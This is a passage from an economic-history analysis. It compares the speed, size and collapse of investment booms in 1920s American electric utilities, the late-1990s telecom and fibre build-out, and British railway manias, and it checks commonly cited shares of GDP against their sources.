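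Customers' own power plants could account for some of the difference. Early stations could not send electricity far, so hotels, streetcar companies and factories often generated their own. These plants still made up more than 40% of the country's generating capacity in 1910. But they needed few power lines, so they cost less per kilowatt than utilities' systems, and including them would probably not double the total. Municipal plants were too small to matter much. Factory motors, electric railways or other equipment would have to account for the rest of the gap. The 0.5% figure for utilities alone has much better support.

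As utility power became cheaper, many factories scrapped their generators and bought electricity instead. By 1940, customers owned only 13% of generating capacity. Some of the growth in utility investment therefore replaced investment that customers would otherwise have made themselves.

A figure of roughly 4% of GDP for the 1920s also circulates, but none of these series comes close to it. To reach 4% in 1924, utilities would have had to spend about $3.4 billion, more than four times Ulmer's estimate. Including electrification spending by factories and other users doesn't easily explain the difference. In 1929, they would have had to spend over $3 billion on top of what utilities spent. That is half of what American businesses spent on all durable equipment, including trucks and farm machinery.

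The 4% figure may come from a mix-up between measures, although this is a guess. The yearly utility shares for 1923 to 1927 happen to add up to 4.0%, so someone may have mistaken their sum for a yearly share. Or someone may have mistaken a share of total investment for a share of GDP, since private utilities accounted for 4.6% of gross private domestic investment in 1929.

From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI* calls electrification's share of investment "unquantified" but describes the boom as on a par with the railways. In Ulmer's series, however, utilities' yearly investment shares of GNP from 1898 to 1930 add up to about 16%, roughly a quarter of the cumulative share for American railroads from 1865 to 1890.

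### Why the spending took decades

A utility had little reason to build far ahead of its customers. It could not store electricity in commercial quantities, so it needed enough capacity to meet peak demand, plus a reserve for breakdowns. Any capacity beyond that stood idle, which was expensive because, as Morehouse explains, a utility typically needed $3 to $7 of plant for each dollar of yearly revenue. The pace of construction therefore depended on how fast customers connected and how much power they used.

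Early equipment also became obsolete quickly. Ulmer assumes that plant installed before 1900 lasted 17 years on average, compared with 37 years for plant installed from 1920 onwards. The coal needed to generate a kilowatt-hour was still falling quickly in the late 1920s, from 2.0 pounds in 1925 to 1.6 in 1930. A factory owner with a working steam engine could reasonably wait for cheaper power.

Then the First World War interrupted construction. The same electric plant cost about twice as much to build in 1920 as in 1915, and in 1918 and 1919 the utilities spent less on new plant than their existing plant lost through depreciation. Some of the boom of the early 1920s therefore made up for construction that had been delayed.

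*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, gives the best-known explanation for the delay in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. The shafts had to turn even if only a few machines were working. Because shafts lost power over distance, owners packed machines close together in multi-storey buildings and arranged them by how much power they needed.

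At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the factory working much as before. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order that work passed through them and switch off idle ones. They could also use lighter, single-storey buildings, because the roof no longer had to carry heavy shafting.

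A company usually had to redesign its factory to get these gains, and few would demolish a serviceable building to do so. Engineers and managers also had to learn what a good electric factory looked like. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, about a quarter in 1909, just over half in 1919 and around four-fifths in 1929. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

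That estimate relies on a comparison between industries, in which those that installed the most motors also tended to have the largest improvement in productivity growth. But a company that built a new factory in the 1920s might have introduced better machines and assembly lines at the same time, so those changes could account for some of the improvement that David credited to motors. The delay is easier to establish, because the motor shares show that the conversion took about thirty years.

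The conversion was still under way at the end of the 1920s. According to Morehouse, utilities sold 34% more electricity to industry in 1929 than in 1926, while industrial production rose by only 15%. Part of the difference came from factories that shut down their own generators.

Homes got electricity on a similar timetable, with about a third connected in 1920 and about two-thirds in 1930. Only a tenth of farms had it in 1930, because a rural line served few customers per mile. A newly connected household might begin with a few lamps and buy a refrigerator years later, so demand kept growing after the line was in place.

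### Holding companies multiplied debt

During the 1920s, holding companies, whose main assets were shares in other companies, took control of a growing number of local utilities. A large group could hire better engineers, connect neighbouring systems and borrow more cheaply than a small-town utility. But promoters also used holding companies to control a great deal of plant with very little of their own money.

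A hypothetical utility has $100 million of plant and earns $6 million a year before interest. It is financed by $50 million of bonds at 5% and $50 million of shares. After $2.5 million of interest, $3.5 million is left for shareholders, a return of 7%. A holding company buys all the shares, borrowing half the price at 5%, and its own shareholders earn 9%. A second holding company buys the first in the same way, and its shareholders earn 13%. Those shareholders have invested $12.5 million and control $100 million of plant. The group's debt has risen from $50 million to $87.5 million, but it has built no new plant.

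Losses grow in the same way. A 20% fall in the utility's earnings before interest cuts the income of the top company's shareholders by nearly three-quarters. After a 30% fall, the top company can't pay its interest, even though the utility still earns well over its own interest bill.

Samuel Insull controlled one of the largest groups. He ran Commonwealth Edison, Chicago's electricity supplier, and owned utilities across many states through a holding company, Middle West Utilities. In 1928 and 1929 he set up two investment companies at the top of the group to protect his control of it. They borrowed from banks and pledged shares in the group's companies as security. As share prices fell, the lenders demanded more shares, until the group had none left to pledge. Middle West and both investment companies went into receivership in April 1932.

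Commonwealth Edison survived, as did most of the companies that generated and sold electricity. In Morehouse's combined accounts for private utilities still operating in 1950, revenue fell by only 13% between 1930 and 1933. Income before interest and similar charges fell by 21%, but still covered those charges about twice over in 1933. Congress responded to the failures with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which restricted holding companies to moderate-sized regional groups.

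The holding-company boom is a poor guide to the timing of construction. Utility investment reached its highest share of GNP in 1924 and was lower in each of the next five years, while speculation in utility shares grew. Holding companies spent much of the money they raised on buying existing companies, which added no capacity. Measuring the construction boom by the securities that utilities and their owners issued would overstate its size and date its peak too late.

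### How far investment fell after 1929

After the stock market crash of October 1929, President Hoover appealed to businesses to keep building, and utilities spent 10% more on construction in 1930 than in 1929. Morehouse credits the appeal, although he assumes that companies were mostly finishing projects they had already committed to. The table combines Ulmer's spending figures with Morehouse's figures for all plants that supplied the public, including publicly owned ones.

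| Year | Private utility capex ($ million) | Share of GNP (%) | Peak demand (million kW) | Capacity (million kW) | Capacity above peak demand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 699 | 0.69 | 19.2 | 29.8 | 55 |
| 1930 | 769 | 0.88 | 19.7 | 32.4 | 64 |
| 1931 | 469 | 0.66 | 19.1 | 33.7 | 76 |
| 1932 | 234 | 0.44 | 18.2 | 34.4 | 89 |
| 1933 | 129 | 0.25 | 18.4 | 34.6 | 88 |
| 1934 | 140 | 0.24 | 19.2 | 34.1 | 78 |
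| 1935 | 187 | 0.28 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 64 |
| 1936 | 292 | 0.37 | 23.9 | 35.1 | 47 |
| 1937 | 454 | 0.53 | 24.7 | 35.6 | 44 |

Spending fell by 83% between 1930 and 1933 and did not return to its 1930 level in dollars until 1947. Its share of GNP depends slightly on the GNP estimate used. With the later official figures in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross National Product*, spending was 0.66% of GNP in 1929 and 0.22% in 1933.

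The Depression explains most of the initial fall. A utility that expects demand to grow by 8% a year has to keep adding stations, but if demand stops growing, it needs almost no new ones. Electricity generation fell by only 14% between 1929 and 1932, while industrial production fell by nearly half, but the 14% drop was enough to remove the need for expansion. Borrowing also became harder, as the average yield on the riskier utility bonds in Morehouse's tables rose from 5.8% in 1929 to 9.4% in 1933. Other industries cut back about as severely. Between 1929 and 1933, new construction across the economy fell by 85% and business equipment fell by 72%.

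Before the crash, utilities had built more capacity than they needed, but not recklessly so. Morehouse says that the less reliable equipment of the mid-1920s required capacity to be 30% to 50% above peak demand. In 1929 it was 55% above. If utilities needed a 50% margin, they had about 1 million kilowatts too much, or half of what the industry added that year. If they needed only 30%, the excess was nearly 5 million kilowatts, or about two years of construction.

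The margin of 89% in 1932 makes the overbuilding look much worse than it was. Peak demand had grown by about 8% a year from 1925 to 1929. If it had kept growing at that rate, capacity in 1932 would have exceeded peak demand by only 43%. At 6% a year, the margin would have been 50%. Most of the surplus in 1932 therefore came from demand falling short of its earlier trend, and utilities could hardly have foreseen a depression of that size.

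Spare capacity did more to prolong the bust than to start it. Peak demand set a new record in 1935, but private utilities spent only $187 million that year, about a quarter of what they spent in 1930. They could meet the recovery in demand with the stations they already had. With a margin of 30% in 1929 and no construction afterwards, they would have needed new capacity by 1935. Ulmer's series leaves out public power, which grew from about 5% of the country's capacity in 1930 to 20% in 1950, so it somewhat overstates how weak electricity investment was in these years.

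### What a slow ramp can measure

Utility investment as a share of GNP rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points a year between 1921 and 1924, and by 0.29 points in 1923, the fastest year. The rise was much slower when measured from before the war. The share averaged 0.6% in 1908–1912 and 0.8% in 1923–1927, a gain of only 0.2 points in fifteen years. That longer period includes the war itself, and the 1921–1924 rise includes the recovery from wartime neglect.

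The share rose by another 0.19 points in 1930, mostly because the economy shrank. If GNP had stayed at its 1929 level, the increase in spending would have raised the share by only 0.07 points. A modeller who calibrates a ramp rate to historical shares should therefore check whether a rise in the share came from higher spending or lower GDP.

The slow ramp reflects how quickly factories rebuilt and households connected, rather than a shortage of power stations. Utilities increased their spending by 81% in 1923 alone, and from 1925 to 1929 their capacity exceeded peak demand by at least 50%. The ramp rate is therefore better evidence about how fast demand for a new technology grows than about the fastest possible pace of construction.

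## What happened in the telecom and fibre boom of the late 1990s?

American telecom companies in the late 1990s built networks years ahead of demand, whereas electric utilities in the 1920s had mostly built as customers connected. The telecom companies' yearly capital spending more than doubled between 1995 and 2000, then fell by more than half. Much of the optical fibre they had buried carried no data for over a decade.

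Optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. Companies bundle many strands into a cable and bury it beside railways and roads or under city streets. Engineers call a strand "lit" once it has equipment at each end to send and receive the light, and "dark" until then.

### New rules and new companies

The break-up of the AT&T telephone monopoly in 1984 brought more competition to long-distance calls, but most Americans still had only one local telephone company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local markets to competition too. According to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004), many new local carriers entered, hoping to lease equipment from the established companies and sell their own services over it.

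The Act can't explain the whole boom. The largest increase in spending came from long-haul companies, which built fibre networks between cities. Long-distance competition was already more than a decade old. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, attribute the boom to changes in technology as well as regulation, and date its start to 1997. Mobile phone companies were also building national networks in these years.

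Doms counts four companies with fibre networks of more than 10,000 route miles in 1990 and ten in 2000. US fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. Many of the new networks connected the same places. Chicago and Minneapolis each ended up with twenty long-haul carriers, up from about five in 1990.

Each company had a reason to build its own large network. A network that links twenty cities is worth more than two that link ten each, and companies expected whoever finished first to win the customers. A telecom consultant told Gerena, a writer for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that in Washington, D.C., each company was laying fibre "next to what was put there last month". The city's mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenching.

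### The mistaken traffic forecasts

Builders expected to fill these networks because they believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. James Crowe, the head of the long-haul company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that this growth proved the supply of fibre could not meet demand. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, but Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that American backbone traffic was only doubling about once a year. After two years, a company that planned for the faster rate would have 64 times the capacity it needed.

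Odlyzko's own estimate was imprecise because most internet companies kept their traffic figures private. He used "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year. The consulting firm RHK put growth at about 200% a year, which would still only triple traffic annually.

The belief had some basis, because internet traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, growing about a hundredfold over those two years. In April 1998 a US Commerce Department paper repeated an estimate that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which it credited to UUNET, one of the largest backbone operators. Odlyzko (2010) cited the paper in a message to a mailing list for network operators, and explained in a second message that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet.

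Anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. If traffic had grown sixteenfold every year from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have increased by a factor of almost 17 million. That would have been about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most users had modems that could send no more than 28,000 bits per second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

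Extra capacity did not attract enough traffic to fill it, either. Odlyzko examined the Swiss academic network's link to the United States. When the network tripled the capacity of this badly congested link at the end of 1998, traffic growth sped up only briefly. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic on the link grew by 88% a year and capacity by 165%, so users filled less and less of it. Universities are not typical customers, but American backbone traffic was growing at a similar rate.

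### Bonds and loans from suppliers

Many of the new companies had little revenue, so they borrowed to build. *The Capex Cycle (2026)*, a research note that compares the telecom and AI booms, reports that telecom companies' share of new high-yield bonds (which pay more because the borrower is riskier) rose from about 15% in 1997 towards half in 2000. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), Level 3 co-founder Kevin O'Hara recalled that the company was spending about $110 million a week on its network. At that pace, Level 3 alone would have accounted for about 5% of the industry's spending in 2000.

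Equipment makers also lent money to their customers. Lucent committed about $8.1 billion to such loans, Nortel $3.1 billion and Cisco $2.4 billion. A carrier could use the loan to buy the lender's equipment, and the lender could record a sale it had funded itself. If the carrier failed, the lender lost a customer and the money it had lent.

The World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026) puts the industry's total debt at about $1 trillion at the time of the crash. That is nearly twice the $513 billion that American telecom and cable companies invested from 1996 to 2001. Some of the debt must have paid for other things, such as takeovers and radio licences, or come from earlier years or other countries. Borrowing is thus a poor measure of how much the industry built, as it was for the holding companies of the 1920s.

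### Capital spending from 1995 to 2004

The most complete yearly figures come from a brief by the trade association USTelecom, *U.S. Broadband Investment Continued Upswing in 2018* (Brogan, 2019). They cover fixed-line, mobile and cable companies and leave out investment abroad. Doms's figures cover publicly traded telecom companies and include some investment abroad. The shares in the table are Brogan's figures divided by official GDP.

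| Year | Telecom and cable capex, Brogan ($ billion) | Share of GDP (%) | Listed telecom companies' capex, Doms ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | – | – | 47 |
| 1996 | 55.1 | 0.68 | – |
| 1997 | 65.0 | 0.76 | – |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 0.79 | – |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 0.95 | – |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 1.15 | 121 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 1.05 | about 91 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 0.66 | 49 |
| 2003 | 57.0 | 0.50 | over 55 (forecast) |
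| 2004 | 57.5 | 0.47 | – |

Telecom spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to Doms's paper. Both figures are often repeated. The World Bank describes the increase as nearly a tripling, but spending in 2000 was about 2.6 times its 1995 level.

The two series agree closely on the peak but differ on 2001. Brogan's total fell by 6% that year, while spending by the companies in Doms's series fell by 25%. A Census Bureau survey recorded a 7% drop, which Doms suspected was too small because so many companies were going bankrupt or announcing cuts. Brogan's series supports the smaller drop, but USTelecom consults the Census survey, so the two sources are not fully independent.

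Fraud also affected the 2001 figures, because the long-distance company WorldCom recorded more than $3.8 billion of running costs as capital spending. Even if Brogan's 2001 total still included all of that, it would be only about 3% too high.

Another common claim is that investment in communications equipment more than doubled between 1996 and 2000. *The Capex Cycle* attributes this to Couper and colleagues and gives the amounts as $62 billion and more than $135 billion, in 1996 dollars. Official growth rates in Doms's paper support the claim, with real investment in communications equipment rising 19.6% a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 2000, or about 2.4-fold overall.

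Equipment investment differs from telecom companies' capex. It includes the switches and routers that banks, shops and universities bought for their own offices, and leaves out the cost of buildings and trenches. Because equipment was getting cheaper, this investment rose faster when adjusted for prices. Without that adjustment, it roughly doubled over those five years.

### From 0.8% to nearly 5% of GDP

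Published figures for the boom's share of GDP range from 0.8% to nearly 5%. The lowest is Van Nieuwerburgh's average for 1996 to 2003. He does not name a source, but the yearly shares in the table average 0.82% over the same years, so his figure is probably right. It is lower than the peak mainly because it includes the early years of the boom and two years of the bust.

Estimates of the peak range from 1% to 1.2% of GDP. Advisor Perspectives reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky uses 1%. Torsten Slok's estimate of 1.2% is close to both Brogan's and Doms's figures. IEEE ComSoc's article says that companies spent around 1% of GDP "over half a decade". This must be a yearly figure, not a five-year total, because Brogan's shares for 1997 to 2001 average 0.94% and add up to 4.7%.

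Telecom investment reaches a peak of about 1.5% of GDP only if it is defined more broadly. One such definition counts the communications equipment that all businesses bought, roughly $118 billion in 2000, plus what telecom companies spent on buildings, trenches and other items. Doms cites a survey in which such items made up 28% of the industry's capex in 1998. Applying that share to 2000 adds about $33 billion, bringing the total to 1.5% of GDP. Dividing the $135 billion of equipment by GDP, both in 1996 dollars, also gives 1.5%, but this is a common mistake because equipment prices had fallen while most other prices had risen. At the prices businesses actually paid, the equipment alone was only about 1.15% of GDP.

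The highest figures cover all information technology (IT). Doms put spending on computers, software and communications equipment at $401.6 billion in 2000, or 3.9% of GDP, and his growth rates imply a share of a little under 3% in 1995. Justin Fox, in Advisor Perspectives, uses a wider category that includes other information-processing equipment, and puts its peak at 4.6% in the last quarter of 2000. Most of this spending would have taken place without a boom, since the share was already near 3% before the boom started.

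Most of the IT boom was also a sensible response to falling prices. Doms compared actual investment with the predictions of a Federal Reserve model in which companies buy more IT as it gets cheaper. In 1998 investment was only about 6% above the model's prediction. The gap widened in 1999, when investment grew by 20.5%, compared with a predicted 14.7%. Doms found few sectors that had clearly overspent, and telecom was by far the largest. He estimated that dot-com companies accounted for less than 5% of the increase in IT spending between 1999 and 2000, though this estimate relies on a rough assumption about how they used their venture capital.

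The best telecom figure to compare with data-centre spending is the carriers' own capex, which peaked at about 1.2% of GDP. Like hyperscalers' capex, it covers what companies spend on buildings and equipment for their own use. The comparison is imperfect because Brogan's figures exclude foreign investment, while hyperscalers report their worldwide spending. The 4.6% figure should be compared with all IT investment today, not with data-centre spending alone.

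Confusing averages with peaks also causes errors. The World Bank puts American hyperscalers' AI spending in 2026 at about 2% of GDP. That is about 1.7 times the telecom boom's peak share and more than double its average for 1996 to 2003, but the World Bank writes that it is more than double the share at the height of the boom.

The carriers' share rose by 0.47 percentage points between 1996 and 2000, and by 0.20 points in its fastest year. The 1.2-point increase on Vanguard's chart is larger than the carriers' entire share in 2000, so it can't refer to their capex.

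Telecom was also a modest part of total business investment. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Capital Expenditures* puts capital spending by all American businesses in 2000 at $1.172 trillion, so telecom and cable companies accounted for about a tenth of the total, compared with half for British railways in 1847.

### Why so much fibre stayed dark

Digging the trench is the expensive part of laying fibre. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) puts the cost of building city networks at $1 million a mile or more. Suppose a trench costs $1 million a mile and each strand adds $500. A 12-strand cable costs $1,006,000 a mile, and a 144-strand cable costs $1,072,000. The larger cable has twelve times as many strands for about 7% more money, and the company that lays it will not have to dig up the street again if demand grows.

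Doms points out that a company could therefore be acting sensibly when it laid far more fibre than it needed. Overbuilding was more expensive where many companies dug separate trenches along the same route. Each company's cable had spare strands, so together they could have met demand with far fewer trenches.

Better equipment then multiplied the data each strand could carry. Before 1996 a strand carried a single beam of light. Dense wavelength-division multiplexing sends many beams of different colours through the same strand, each with its own data. In 1996 the best systems sent eight beams and carried 20 billion bits per second in total. By 2000 they could send 160 beams and carry 400 billion bits per second, twenty times as much.

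Route mileage grew by a factor of about 2.2 over the same four years. If every cable had the same number of strands, and every strand had the best equipment of its day, total capacity would have grown by a factor of about 45. Traffic that doubled every year would have grown by a factor of only 16. The new equipment also worked on many older cables, so a company that had not laid new cable could compete by upgrading what it owned.

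Carriers did not buy equipment for most of this potential capacity. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that they could install the costly electronics in stages, adding as little as one channel at a time. Most of the unused capacity was fibre without these electronics, so it cost much less than its size suggests.

### How much of the fibre was in use?

The World Bank cites a 2002 article by the journalist Yochi Dreazen for the claim that only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use that year. That number is suspiciously close to a 2001 estimate by analysts at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, who put the share of capacity in use, rather than of lines, at about 3%. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* explains that this was the average share carrying active traffic. It left out capacity that carriers reserve as a backup against faults, which one of the analysts put at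 about 40% of a typical network.

According to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, the same study estimated that carriers had lit 35% of their fibre. This is compatible with the 3% estimate. If the 3% covers dark strands as well as lit ones, the average lit strand was carrying about 9% of its capacity.

The Seattle Times reported in January 2002 that about 95% of the cable laid during the boom was dark, or unused, often because companies ran out of money before connecting nearby buildings. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that carriers had lit only 10% of the channels in the 10% of fibres that carried traffic, which would be 1% of all channels if every fibre had the same number.

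Some people in the industry denied there was a glut. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* describes a study by the consulting firm TeleChoice, which found that demand was at least 70% of supply on 14 of 22 routes. The study probably counted only capacity that carriers had already equipped, since the gap between 70% and 3% is otherwise hard to explain. A route can be short of working equipment while most of its fibre is unlit.

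The share of strands lit is the best of these measures for judging how much construction was premature. By that measure, between 5% and 35% of the fibre was in use around 2002. The 3% figure overstates the waste because it compares traffic with capacity that carriers could have bought but mostly had not.

### How far investment fell

Capital spending fell by 52% between 2000 and 2003 in Brogan's series, and by 60% between 2000 and 2002 among Doms's listed companies. Some of the difference comes from cable companies, which only Brogan counts. Companies that collapsed may also have dropped out of Doms's sample. By 2003 investment was 0.50% of GDP, below its 1996 level of 0.68%.

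Long-haul companies cut their spending the most, and the new local carriers cut theirs by nearly 80%. The established local telephone companies, which had millions of paying customers, kept investing, but at a lower rate. In December 2004, Lightwave's *Telecom-carrier capex on the rise* reported the first worldwide increase since the crash, although some groups of North American carriers were still cutting.

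Annual investment has never returned to its peak in dollar terms. American broadband companies invested $80.0 billion in 2018 and $89.6 billion in 2024, according to USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025). The 2024 figure is only 0.3% of GDP. The bust only partly explains such a long decline, because equipment also kept improving and carriers could often expand capacity without digging new trenches.

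### Bankruptcies and losses

Warning signs appeared before the peak. Iridium, a satellite telephone company, had invested about $6 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, and private investors later bought it for $25 million, according to the Australian research firm Caslon. Telecom investment still rose by 29% in 2000.

The World Bank counted 23 telecom companies that went bankrupt in the bust. Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, filed in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom filed in July with $41 billion of debt and reported assets of about $104 billion. It was the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost 95% of their value.

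Lenders to WorldCom and Global Crossing had about $53 billion at risk. Their final losses were smaller, because creditors usually recover something in a bankruptcy. The industry's $1 trillion of debt is a much worse guide to losses, since companies that stayed in business owed a large part of it. Shareholders lost more. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that telecom companies' market value fell by $2 trillion, and that telecom services lost nearly 193,000 jobs between January 2000 and November 2003.

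### A mild recession

The American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, and GDP still grew by about 1% that year. Doms calculates that IT investment added about three-quarters of a percentage point to annual growth from 1998 to 2000 and subtracted 0.4 points in 2001, a swing of more than one percentage point.

Telecom companies caused much of this swing. Doms estimates that their IT spending fell by $22 billion in 2001, more than two-thirds of the total decline, and that they accounted for nearly all of the smaller decline in 2002. His 2001 estimate assumes that the industry cut its capital spending by 20%, so that estimate is too high if Brogan's series, which shows a 6% drop, is right.

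The damage was limited partly because telecom investment was a small share of the economy. In Brogan's series, that investment fell by 0.1% of GDP in 2001 and 0.4% in 2002. Other companies soon started buying technology again, and total IT investment grew by more than 15% during 2003. The Federal Reserve also cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which supported spending on homes and cars.

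### How the cables were eventually used

Much of the fibre sat idle for over a decade, until video streaming and other services absorbed a large part of it in the early 2010s, according to IEEE ComSoc. If only 3% of capacity was in use and traffic doubled every year, the networks would have filled up in about five years. Better equipment helps explain the delay. By 2004 the best systems could carry 1.6 trillion bits per second on one strand, four times as much as in 2000, so carriers could upgrade the strands already in use and leave the others idle.

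Long-haul prices fell sharply in the meantime, by around 90% on some measures cited in *The Capex Cycle*. Customers benefited from the cheap capacity, as did companies that bought networks from bankrupt owners for much less than they had cost to build. The glass fibre stays usable for decades, so the wait did it little harm. The electronics aged much faster, and carriers have replaced them several times while keeping the boom-era cables in the ground.

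## How fast do investment booms rise, how long do they last and how do they end?

British railway investment in the 1840s rose about eighteen times as fast as American telecom investment in the 1990s, measured in percentage points of GDP a year. The timing of the two booms was much more similar. Each took three or four years to peak, and spending then fell by more than half within three years.

### From take-off to peak

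The table compares these two booms with the others in Britain and the United States. The British figures are based on Odlyzko's work, the utility figures on Ulmer's and the telecom figures on Brogan's. Take-off is the last year before the investment share began to rise steeply. A dash means there are no reliable yearly figures.

| Boom | Share before (% of GDP) | Peak share (% of GDP) | Years from take-off to peak | Ramp rate (points a year) | Fall in investment within three years of the peak | Wider economy |
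|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1836–39 | about 0.7 | about 2 | 3 | about 0.4 | half at most | Depression for most of the period |
| British railways, 1844–47 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 3 | 2.1 | 70% | Financial crisis in 1847, with several causes |
| British railways, 1861–65 | about 1.5 | about 3.5 | 4 | about 0.5 | – | Banking panic in 1866 |
| American railroads, early 1870s | – | – | – | – | over 70% by 1875 (miles of track laid) | Banking panic in 1873, then a long recession |
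| American railroads, 1880s | – | 4 to 6 | – | – | – | Panic in 1893, six years after the peak |
| American electric utilities, 1921–24 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 3 | 0.18 | under a quarter | No slump until 1929 |
| American telecom, 1996–2000 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 4 | 0.12 | 52% | Eight-month recession in 2001 |

For British railways in the 1840s, the ramp rate is:

(7.3 − 1.0) ÷ (1847 − 1844) = 6.3 ÷ 3 = 2.1 percentage points a year

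This is an average, and the share rose faster in some years. The share for British railways rose 2.8 points in 1846 alone. The row for the 1860s is the roughest, because its starting share is an average for the 1850s and its peak is an estimate based on several years' spending.

Vanguard's chart of investment booms adds two American industries. Investment in car manufacturing rose by about 1.3 percentage points of GDP in the five years after the Second World War, a ramp rate of 0.26 points a year. Investment in oil and gas rose by a little over 1.2 points in three to four years from the start of 1980, or about 0.35 points a year. The oil and gas rate may be too low, because American drilling peaked at the end of 1981. If the same rise took two years, the rate would be 0.6 points a year.

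The chart's railroad line rises about as fast as the car line. According to Vanguard's notes, the railroad line starts in 1850, so it covers the boom before the Civil War but not the larger waves of the 1870s and 1880s. Most American booms with usable figures gained between 0.1 and 0.4 points a year, and Britain's boom in the 1840s was far outside that range.

### Results that depend on the definition

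The railway boom of the 1840s rose fastest on every reasonable definition. Its ramp rate is 1.9 points a year using Mitchell's estimate of the peak, 6.7% of GDP, and 1.6 points when counting from 1843, when the share was also 1.0%. The boom was also the fastest in percentage terms, with railways' share of GDP growing by about 94% a year between 1844 and 1847, compared with 35% for utilities and 14% for telecom.

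The order of the slower booms is much less certain. Utilities look faster than telecom partly because the measurement starts just after the First World War. Measured from before the war, their share rose by only about 0.02 points a year.

How fast the telecom boom rose depends on which purchases count. Ahamed (2026), an economist and historian of financial crises, includes all investment in information technology, which rose from 3% of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% at its peak in 2000. That is an increase of up to 0.4 percentage points a year, more than three times the rate for the telecom companies' own spending. Doms includes only computers, software and communications equipment, which gives about 0.2 points a year.

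The size of the fall depends less on definitions. Telecom investment fell 52% in dollars and 57% as a share of GDP, and British railway investment fell 70% in pounds and 66% as a share. Utilities are the exception, because the size of their fall depends on which year counts as the peak. Their investment share peaked in 1924 and then declined slowly, but their spending fell 83% between 1930 and 1933.

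Some fall after a peak is certain, because the peak is by definition the highest year. These figures can therefore show how steeply booms end, but they are not evidence that booms end. The time from take-off to peak has a similar weakness, because historians choose the starting year after seeing the whole boom and naturally pick the year in which the steep part began. A forecaster in 1845 could not have known whether the boom had two years left or ten.

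### Three in four build-outs ended in a bust

William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries to estimate how often booms fail, which a handful of famous cases cannot show. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that he found about 200 booms that needed a physical build-out, and that three in four of these ended in a bust. Its examples include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

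Warren and Gildea's article does not define a boom or a bust, or explain how Gildea chose the technologies, and the result depends heavily on all three. If only a steep rise in share prices counts as a boom, busts will be common because prices have a long way to fall. If a 30% drop in share prices counts as a bust, an ordinary stock market decline could qualify even when the technology was doing well.

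The 58% figure measures shareholders' losses, which can differ greatly from the fall in construction. In Britain in the 1830s, railway investment kept rising for two years after share prices collapsed. Losses also vary widely between companies in the same bust. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had risen from £50 to £120 and then fell 83% to £20 by the end of 1849. Charles Darwin's largest railway holding, in the London and North Western, had fallen by about 55%.

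The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. Many technologies crashed in the same few panics, so the 200 booms are not independent. The margin of error on the three-in-four figure is therefore wider than the roughly six percentage points it would be for independent booms. A simple count also gives the bicycle boom as much weight as the railway boom, which mattered far more to the economy.

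*Is there an AI bubble going on? (2025)*, a blog post that quotes a press article, cites a 2018 study with a similar result. The study found that 37 of 51 innovations in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, or 73%, led to investment bubbles, though most were not calamitous. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because 73% is the share of innovations that led to bubbles and Gildea's figure is the share of booms that ended in busts. Three-quarters of his 200 booms is about 150 busts, or only about a fifth of the 800 technologies he started with.

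Warren and Gildea also compare AI with past busts. As in those busts, investors can buy shares in companies that specialise in the new technology, and outside funding, often debt, pays for much of the construction. They see a difference in demand. Companies in past busts built ahead of paying customers, while AI infrastructure revenue now covers, by their estimate, 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. That revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

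However, investment can fall even when companies already have customers. Electric utilities had customers for most of what they built in the 1920s, but they still stopped building when the economy collapsed.

### The booms that people forget

Famous booms are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that were very large or ended badly. Odlyzko calls Britain's railway boom of the 1830s, which was about half the size of the next railway boom and eventually repaid its investors, "unaccountably neglected". He finds that even well-known economists such as Walter Bagehot and Joseph Schumpeter typically looked only at the early fall in share prices and missed the years of construction and the profits that followed.

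American highway building was larger than some famous investment booms, although most lists of booms omit it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that building the interstate system took an average of 1.6% of GDP from 1956 to 1973, twice his average for the much shorter telecom boom. That would total about $230 billion, well above the federal government's later estimate of $129 billion for the whole interstate system, so his figure probably includes other roads. Governments paid for the highways, largely with fuel taxes, so there were no highway stocks that could crash.

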